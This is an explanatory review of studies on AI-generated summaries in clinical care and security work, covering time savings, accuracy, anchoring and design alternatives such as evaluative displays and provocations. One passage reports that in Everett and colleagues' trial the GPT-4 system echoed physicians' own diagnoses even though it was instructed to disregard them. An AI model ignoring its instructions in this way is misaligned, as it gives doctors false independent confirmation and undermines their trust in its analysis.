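Real summary tools have mostly been used in clinics where the time pressure comes from a full list of appointments. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, followed 22 volunteer clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York after their record system began showing a short GPT-4 summary whenever they opened a chart before a visit. For the 17 with complete data, the average time the system logged for reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes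 22 seconds per visit in the three months before the tool arrived to 3 minutes 4 seconds in a three-month period afterwards.

With summaries, clinicians saved an average of about 18 seconds per patient, or six minutes over a day of 20 patients, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Eleven clinicians got faster and six got slower. The average counts every clinician equally, but those who already read quickly saw most of the patients and saved almost nothing, so the saving per patient was probably closer to ten seconds.

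Nearly all of the time saved came from the six slowest readers, who went from 5:58 to 5:09, while the other eleven went from 1:57 to 1:56. Silberlust and colleagues suggest that hospitals might give the tool first to people who spend longest on charts. This is sensible if slow readers have more complicated patients, but they warn that the pattern may partly be regression to the mean. A clinician who happened to have unusually difficult patients in the autumn would be classed as slow, and would probably speed up in the winter without the tool. The study had no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

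The researchers did not measure whether clinicians made better or worse decisions. Five of the 22 said they sometimes read the summary and skipped the full notes, so part of the time saved may have come from seeing less of the evidence. Clinicians gave feedback on 444 summaries and marked 19 percent as too short or missing something important, and 3 percent as inaccurate or made up. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking blood thinners.

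### Four minutes saved with Scout

A randomised trial at Duke University's hospitals found a much larger saving. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had developed that searches a patient's whole record in response to a typed request. It can return a summary or a completed note template, with each claim linked to its source.

Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed five cases with Scout, whose output they had to verify, and five with the patient record alone, in random order. Seven were senior doctors, and the rest included trainees, nurse practitioners and transplant coordinators. The tasks imitated real work, such as filling in the form a cancer team needs before discussing a patient. Nobody worked on patients they already knew.

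With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6 percent (95 percent interval 31 to 44). The times include typing the request and waiting for the answer. The seven senior doctors who had designed the tasks scored every form from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participant had produced it. They rated forms completed with Scout 0.84 points higher for completeness, 0.20 higher for accuracy and 0.05 higher for relevance.

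The last two differences could easily be due to chance, but Gao and colleagues designed the trial to show only that quality did not fall by much (non-inferiority). They decided in advance to accept an average loss of up to half a point. The intervals ruled out a loss that large on all three scores, and for accuracy they ruled out any loss above 0.2 points. On this scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors and a 7 means an error of moderate relevance. An average loss of 0.2 would be equivalent to one form in five dropping by one point, so the trial does not rule out a modest number of extra mistakes.

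Verma and colleagues found no significant time saving with their linked summaries of heart failure patients. Their result may differ from Scout's because their physicians answered a fixed set of questions from a fixed summary, whereas Scout's users could ask for exactly what the form required. Scout could also produce text in the required format, so part of the four minutes may have been writing time.

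Participants in the Scout trial mostly found facts and put them in the right place. Many clinicians spend a large part of their day doing this, so a tool that makes it a third faster is valuable. But a participant could complete a form perfectly without suspecting that the diagnosis at the top was wrong. When the researchers checked every claim in Scout's output for five patients, they found only a few kinds of mistake, one of which was relying on an old finding that a later note had contradicted. This mistake would matter far more to someone deciding whether to keep a diagnosis than to someone filling in a form about it.

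### More notes or a better overview

*The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which the task was closer to sensemaking. Physicians received the records of three real patients with several long-term illnesses, and had to write an account of each case and a plan for care. *Dignity Care* (Berntsen, Steinsbekk and colleagues, 2025) describes records of between 900 and 3,000 pages, and participants who were either family doctors or early in their careers.

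The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to three groups. The first had notes from a single provider, such as the family doctor. The second also had notes from hospitals and social services. The third had all of these notes plus a tool called DigiTeam, which added summaries, a list of health problems and a timeline. A geriatrician and two family doctors had written ideal answers, and the physicians scored a point for each statement they included from those answers, up to 67.

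Access to more notes raised the average score by only 0.5 points (interval −2.3 to 3.3). Adding DigiTeam raised it by a further 6.5 points (3.2 to 9.8), and the physicians took no longer. For these patients, the extra notes seem to have been useful only when DigiTeam organised them.

The scores don't measure how much of the gain came from better understanding. A physician who copied statements from a good summary would earn the same points as one who worked them out. For instance, the researchers asked physicians to include the patient's own priorities in their accounts, and the summaries covered these. The trial also tested the summaries together with the timeline and the problem list, so either of those may have contributed more to the gain than the summaries did. Steinsbekk and colleagues do not specify in their abstract whether a machine wrote the summaries, so the trial is better evidence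 about how a good overview helps a reader than about how well machines produce one.

### Larger trials of chart summaries

The largest known trial of this kind of tool is at the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* (ClinicalTrials.gov NCT07438743) describes a plan to randomise 284 outpatient physicians to 90 days with or without machine summaries from the company that supplies their record system. According to Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial records, the trial began on 23 February 2026, and the researchers planned to finish on 1 May. UCLA does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

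The trial has 284 physicians and a proper comparison group, so it should answer the question about time that the New York study could not. Its main outcome, however, is how demanding physicians rate preparing for a visit, on a scale from 0 to 400. Time spent on charts is a secondary outcome. The tool summarises at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, roughly 4,000 words, so it would cover only a small part of a record several hundred pages long.

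*AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a similar trial that the University of North Carolina plans to run with 150 outpatient specialists. Half will get a summary tool immediately and the others will wait eight weeks. The trial will also mainly measure workload, time and users' experience.

Two recent studies in intensive care, where decisions are more urgent, rely mainly on clinicians' opinions. Fifteen doctors in Seoul alternated between work periods with and without ChatGPT as a reference tool and answered repeated questionnaires about workload, confidence and usefulness, according to Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*. They finished in May 2026. A study at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam is more relevant to summaries because its tool prepares an overview of each patient's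 stay before the daily round. But it has no randomised comparison group, and its main outcome is whether the planned 25 clinicians find the tool acceptable and practical, according to its Syfrah record.

### Writing a summary and reading one

Some of the most impressive figures about AI summaries come from studies of the people who write them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a Korean study, found that the median time to write a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 when doctors had a machine-generated draft, and the notes were also more complete and correct. But doctors write discharge notes after making most of their decisions, so the result shows little about how a summary affects the decisions of someone who reads it first.

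Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) also reports a small pilot in which burnout fell significantly and errors were rare, but the writing time saved was modest compared with how much effort doctors felt they had saved. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a similar gap among people reading summaries. Staff in a radiation oncology department who received machine summaries believed they were saving a combined total of about 560 minutes a day, but this did not always mean they spent less time reviewing charts.

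The evidence from cyber defence is also mixed. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* reports experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Of the summaries that models wrote without an analyst, 35 percent omitted critical details and 42 percent contained inaccuracies. Analysts who worked with a model needed less effort to write a summary, and their summaries were easier to read. These analysts were writing for other people, often with legal consequences. The experiments did not cover readers who have to act on such a summary, such as an engineer who joins an outage an hour late.

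*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security teams, describes Microsoft's trial of its own assistant with 149 novice analysts. They worked 25.9 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate, and they improved most, by 46.2 percent, at summarising incidents. Novices have more to gain from such help, so experts might not improve as much. The survey also describes 45 working analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to make sense of what they were looking at and to gather context. This shows what professionals want from these tools, but the researchers did not measure whether the analysts' investigations improved.

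### Which outcomes bear on sensemaking

The four studies of people reading summaries or syntheses found different benefits, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Time | Accuracy or quality | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues, synthesis alone | No significant difference | No significant difference in right decisions | More effective than no support |
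| Silberlust and colleagues | 18 seconds less per visit, not significant | Decisions not measured | 68% rated its usefulness good or better |
| Gao and colleagues | 37.6% less per task | More complete forms, accuracy at least nearly as good | Less workload, slightly worse performance |
| Steinsbekk and colleagues | No difference | 6.5 points higher out of 67 | Better support from the information |

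Users' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. The trauma clinicians ranked the synthesis as more effective than having no support, although it had not clearly improved their decisions. Scout's users made the opposite mistake, rating their own performance slightly worse with the tool while the blinded doctors rated their work as more complete. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding facts yourself makes you feel familiar with them. If so, Scout's users may have been partly right to doubt themselves even though their forms were good, since city councillors who began with a chatbot in Zhi and colleagues' experiment also remembered less of their documents.

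Which of two summaries experts prefer has even less to do with sensemaking. When emergency physicians compared machine-written and physician-written one-liners, they already had the patient's notes and did not have to make a diagnosis. Their ratings measure which one-liner they preferred, but not what they would have thought about the patient from the one-liner alone.

With Scout, the average rating for mental demand fell from 38 to 21 out of 100. This drop is hard to interpret because both searching through notes and working out why two facts don't fit together are demanding. Less searching would leave experts more attention for the case, but the rating would also fall if Scout reduced how much they thought about it. Shorter completion times are also hard to interpret, since the intelligence analysts who finished their briefings soonest made the most mistakes.

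Accuracy bears more directly on sensemaking, because a person who has the wrong frame will usually make the wrong decision. But average accuracy can rise even when doctors do worse on the patients who most need an expert. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients have what they appear to have, while the other 20 resemble the man with the blood clot. Without a summary, doctors correctly diagnose 90 percent of the ordinary cases and 60 percent of the misleading ones, or 84 patients in all. Now suppose a summary raises accuracy to 95 percent on the ordinary cases and lowers it to 45 percent on the misleading ones. The total rises to 85, so a trial would show a small improvement even though doctors got three more of the misleading cases wrong.

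To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to 45 percent on misleading cases, researchers would need about 170 such cases with the summary and 170 without it, even if every decision were independent. If only a fifth of cases were misleading, each group would need about 850 patients. Researchers can reduce that number by choosing difficult cases on purpose, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, but their borderline children were not necessarily misleading cases. A doctor has reason to hesitate over a child whose risk is hard to judge, whereas the man's record points firmly towards heart failure.

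Mastrianni and colleagues recorded every answer a clinician gave during a case, not just the last one. This may be the most informative measurement for sensemaking, though it gets the least attention. With enough cases, such records could show whether a summary makes people slower to abandon a wrong answer or quicker to give up a right one. People in their experiment changed too few answers for a precise comparison, but recording answers as a case unfolds is easy, and a trial of a real summary tool could do it with simulated patients.

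## Summary designs that keep the expert reasoning

Most of the tools in these trials produced a finished paragraph, a completed form or a fixed panel of findings. A machine could present the same facts in ways that leave more of the sensemaking to the expert. Voshell, Guarino and colleagues (2014) interviewed intelligence analysts and argued that earlier software had largely failed to help them balance narrowing down an explanation with looking more widely, because it was too often designed to replace their reasoning. But software that supports reasoning can take longer to use, so a doctor with two minutes may be unable to use a design that suits an analyst with a day.

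### Abnormal values and change over time

Before their trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked physicians at a children's hospital what a display should include. In a survey, 17 of 19 wanted it to name the recommended treatments, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind them. The researchers then showed mock-ups to nine emergency physicians, six of whom preferred versions that marked both abnormal values and changes over time. The final display showed how many findings were abnormal and how severe they were, and used colour to mark changes in vital signs.

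In this design, the machine points out cues and the clinician decides what kind of case they add up to, which is meant to protect the clinician's skill at recognition. Changes matter because the same reading can come from very different patients. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are identical at one moment. The paper is criticising models that make predictions from snapshots, but a summary that gives only "oxygen level 90 percent" has the same defect. Adding "down from 96 an hour ago" fixes this by showing which way the patient's oxygen level is moving.

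In the trauma experiment, this display did not clearly improve decisions, but it did not slow them down. The experiment compared the whole display with no display, so it can't show whether the marks helped. One surgical trainee worried that the display might emphasise the wrong finding. Few others had concerns about the display, because they saw a display of facts as objective. A badly chosen mark might therefore get less scrutiny than a bad recommendation.

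A mark should also appear next to the value it describes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), an AI system stated that a patient had a fever when his temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). A physician noticed because they had the case available. Someone who read only "fever" in a summary would have had no reason to question it.

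Another design marks what is unusual for this kind of patient. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams on rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for complex sepsis cases. Each physician had four cases, three with AI support. The system compared the patient with the 100 most similar past patients and could show eight kinds of information, which the researchers call reasoning cues. One cue listed the patient's most typical features, and another listed the most unusual.

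For one woman, the cue for unusual features listed a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. But her notes described a recent heart scan that showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue spent extra time on this contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. The six physicians who had no AI for this case each gave her at most a litre. The researchers saw no sign that the list of typical features influenced anyone.

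If this holds more widely, a summary should give more space to what is odd about a case than to another fact that fits. But only five people saw the cue for this patient, and the researchers did not measure whether the physicians' decisions were right, so the extra fluid may have been a mistake.

### Summaries that grow with the case

Process-oriented support gives people information as they reason instead of an answer at the end. The trauma display did this by adding each finding as the voice reported it. A clinician who receives findings one at a time can form an expectation and notice when the next finding contradicts it, which is harder with a finished paragraph. In an emergency, the machine often has to work this way because it receives the facts no earlier than the team does.

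Mastrianni and colleagues note that an early recommendation might stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but the machine would have few facts to base it on. Waiting would give the machine more facts, but the team might have committed to a treatment by then.

A growing summary can also let the reader choose which facts it includes. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered information one piece at a time to choose between two options, and typed notes on whatever seemed important. On request, a chatbot summarised only those notes, then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. Some participants got a summary of the gist, and others got a more literal one that kept the details.

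People with this support chose more accurately and felt more confident than people without it, especially when useful information arrived unpredictably. Those given the gist seemed to combine the evidence more efficiently, while those given the details explored more. The person alone chooses the data, so the machine cannot drop a fact she thought important, but it also cannot restore one she overlooked. If the emergency doctor never noted the swollen calf, it would not appear in her summary.

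Typing notes is also impractical during a resuscitation, though a colleague might be able to record them. Quan and Chin did not test experts in an emergency. This limitation is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, found that most used novices.

### Asking for the expert's view first

A system can hold back its account until the expert has recorded her own. This keeps the machine's account from shaping her first frame and lets her compare the two. Physicians in the study of reasoning cues thought a list of unusual features would help only after they had formed their own impression. One said, "I still want to look through first myself". *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions variants for AI-written text in which people have to read the material, highlight passages or form their own view first.

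Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. They gave 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the other, they answered first with ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Both groups could see a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and included a critique of each diagnosis.

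Physicians scored 75 percent on their own, 82 percent when they answered first and revised after seeing the AI, and 85 percent when they saw the AI first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). They averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who answered first. That difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

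On these figures, asking for the expert's view first adds a minute or more and gains nothing. However, the AI alone scored 87 percent, well above the physicians working alone. When the AI is that much better than the physicians, any design that brings them closer to its answers will look good. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order would have protected physicians better from a wrong account. The gain from 75 to 82 percent may come partly from looking at a case twice, since nobody took a second look without the AI.

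Experts who answer before seeing the AI's analysis can still be misled by it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Physicians who had diagnosed correctly on their own sometimes switched to a wrong suggestion.

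The AI could also anchor on the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues' system received them along with the case, and they sometimes influenced it even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3 percent of the time when the AI went first. A doctor who sees the AI repeat her own diagnosis may mistake it for independent confirmation. An obvious remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives her answer.

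The main objection to this design is that steps that slow people down may be unusable in an emergency. People also often dislike such steps. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users who had to wait for the machine's advice, or make a provisional decision first, rated the system less useful and became less likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right. In another study they cite, ophthalmologists objected to a system that prompted them to justify some of their decisions. Everett and colleagues found much less resistance. At least 95 percent of physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, but these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and no patients were waiting for treatment.

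The trauma experiment suggests a better approach. Many of its clinicians had already answered when the recommendation appeared, so it served as a check on their own view without adding a step. Designers could likewise time a summary to appear after the expert has had a chance to form a view in the normal course of work. For example, an emergency doctor could hear the paramedic's report and examine the patient while the machine reads the record, then see the summary when she turns back to the screen. She would still need time to use it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency crews, cites studies showing that people follow AI advice less blindly when they have enough time after seeing it.

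### Evidence for and against rival explanations

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend", where a system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. For the breathless seventy-year-old, an evaluative display might look like this:

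| Finding | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Two admissions this year for fluid on the lungs | For | Little bearing |
| Breathlessness worse when lying flat | For | Little bearing |
| Racing heart and low oxygen | Fits | Fits |
| Swelling in the left calf only, after a flight | Against | For |

The table is meant to preserve the doctor's comparison of frames by showing her at a glance which findings do not help her choose between them. But the machine has chosen the two columns, so a doctor who reads the table may not think of a diagnosis it leaves out, such as pneumonia.

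Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 members of the British public. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

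The recommendations did change how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with a threshold from signal detection theory:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *c* means she demands more evidence. In the three groups with recommendations, *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. In the group with evidence alone, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance.

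An example shows how large this effect is. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline value of *c* was 1.16, which is strict. With that threshold and a modest ability to tell real themes from false ones (*Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) = 1), a person would accept about 25 percent of real themes and 5 percent of false ones. If *c* fell by 0.19, she would accept 32 percent of real themes and 7 percent of false ones. If half of the themes were real, she would then be right slightly more often. A lower threshold is therefore not worse in itself, but it becomes a problem where false positives are harmful, as when an investigator names a suspect. The person may also not know that her standard has changed.

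Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not prevent this shift in threshold, because people who knew more about the task shifted theirs just as much. This is weak evidence about doctors or analysts, since the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate.

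The extra effort may help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only an AI's explanations learned more than those without AI, but those who got a recommendation after deciding did not. A hospital might therefore use evaluative displays to train junior doctors, even if the displays are too slow for a crowded night.

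### When leaving the choice open does not help

The most direct evidence against less prescriptive designs comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment by the team that studied reasoning cues. In it, 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six difficult written cases. The AI gave each physician either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

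| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12), although the researchers had expected the open-ended advice to protect physicians' reasoning. The single-recommendation group also did better than physicians without AI, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The typical decision took 106 seconds.

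When the recommendation was poor, physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drug. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the recommendation. Physicians also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than they would have without AI (26.8 against 8.0 percent), and did so about as readily when it was poor.

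A single plan may be easier to argue with than a list. One physician found it "frustrating" to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. These responses count against the assumption that experts reason better whenever a machine leaves the choice to them. They are weaker evidence against evaluative AI, because the lists named treatments without giving the evidence for and against each one.

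A summary that mentions a possible treatment, even in passing, can influence a physician in some of the ways a recommendation would. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, every AI display for one elderly man mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve went on to do so.

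### Short challenges

A provocation is a brief criticism attached to a machine's output to make the reader question her frame. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested provocations with 24 people who were drawing up shortlists, as an employer does with job applicants. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the candidates. For some participants, each criterion came with a plain warning of at most two sentences about a risk, a bias or an alternative.

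The provocations led some participants to think more critically about the task and their own reasoning. Participants' reactions depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, how much they already knew, and whether they could act on the criticism. The study explored how people experienced the provocations and did not establish that they lead to better shortlists. Drosos and colleagues took the idea from education, where Salomon had found that occasional questions during reading produced a lasting improvement in students' comprehension.

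A provocation for the emergency doctor might read, "Heart failure alone would not usually cause swelling in one calf." She can read that in a few seconds and act on it by looking at the patient's leg. "Consider other diagnoses" is just as short but doesn't tell her what to check.

A recommendation that conflicts with the expert's view can have the same effect, as some of the trauma clinicians found, but one surgeon found such recommendations "discomfiting" and began to second-guess decisions. In the sepsis experiment, seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Five of the seven had seen the single recommendation, which fits that group's better results, but so few comments are weak evidence.

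Readers will probably stop noticing challenges that appear on every summary. The challenges also take time. If each one takes 20 seconds to read and consider, a department spends 33 minutes on them for every 100 patients. That falls to less than seven minutes if challenges appear only when a recorded fact contradicts the leading explanation, and this happens for 20 of those patients. But a doctor may then come to treat a summary without a challenge as safe, even when the system has missed a contradiction. The sepsis researchers suggest a similar compromise, in which a system shows its most direct information first, lets the user open more detail, and flags cases that look complex.

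### What is missing, stale or disputed

The trauma clinicians trusted the display of facts more than the recommendations, so Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the display should also show what is missing. Their display showed the findings the team had collected but not the ones still to come. Listing the missing findings might have made clinicians consider whether to wait before they answered.

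A list of what the record does not contain is meant to keep experts looking for further data. It can also prevent the common mistake of reading "no examination of the legs recorded" as "no leg swelling", which implies that somebody looked when perhaps nobody did.

Old and disputed claims need a date and a source beside them. The analyst who wrongly reported the end of the Cluster satellite programme would have been less likely to do so if the summary had included a line such as "programme over, according to one of its scientists on 5 June; later reports describe plans to rebuild". This line is longer than "programme over" but takes far less time to read than the reports.

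A complete list of gaps would be useless, since every patient lacks hundreds of tests. The machine would have to pick the few gaps that could change the decision, which brings back the problem of judging relevance without knowing what the reader has in mind. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate how likely a missing result is to change its recommendation, how long the result will take, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A doctor might then wait half an hour for a scan if the patient's oxygen is steady, but not if it is falling. They have not tested this, and it would require good predictions of all three.

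### Rewriting one summary

At half past two in the morning, the breathless man has been in the department for almost two hours. A doctor who is taking over his care might read this:

*Seventy-year-old man with known heart failure and two admissions this year for fluid on the lungs. He did not renew his water tablets and is now breathless, worse when lying flat. His oxygen is low. He has had an injection to remove fluid and remains under observation.*

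Every sentence is true, and together they explain his condition and suggest that the treatment is under way. A version that leaves more of the reasoning to her might read:

*Breathless man, 70. Oxygen 93% at 00:50, 91% at 01:40 and 88% at 02:30 on the same oxygen supply.*

*For heart failure: known diagnosis, two admissions this year for fluid on the lungs, water tablets not renewed, worse lying flat.*

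*Does not fit: only the left calf is swollen, since a long flight (triage nurse, 00:50). An injection at 01:10 made him pass urine, but his breathing is no easier.*

*Open: nobody has recorded looking for a clot. Last heart scan 14 months ago.*

The new version opens with the trend, so her first anchor is the man's decline rather than a diagnosis. It keeps the evidence for heart failure, which may still be the right diagnosis, and now puts the injection next to its result. It also keeps the nurse's description of the swelling, "left calf only", which is specific enough for her to check, and includes who saw it and when.

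The last line is the hardest to justify because mentioning a clot comes close to recommending a test. "One-sided swelling unexplained" would leave more of the reasoning to the doctor, and an experienced one would probably think of a clot anyway. A tired or junior doctor might not, and the sepsis experiment suggests that physicians can do well with a direct suggestion they are free to adjust. In an emergency, the direct wording is probably better.

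The rewritten summary has 84 words instead of 47. At 240 words a minute, it takes about nine seconds longer to read. The system could also show only the first line until she has seen the patient, and the rest when she returns to the screen, so she could form her own view without an extra step. Nobody has tested this version, and it works only if the nurse's note has reached the record and the system detects that the calf does not fit.

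The summary will sometimes lead a clinician to investigate the wrong thing. If the patient tells her that he pulled a calf muscle while lifting his suitcase, she may have lost a minute asking about it, but she still has to explain why his oxygen is falling.
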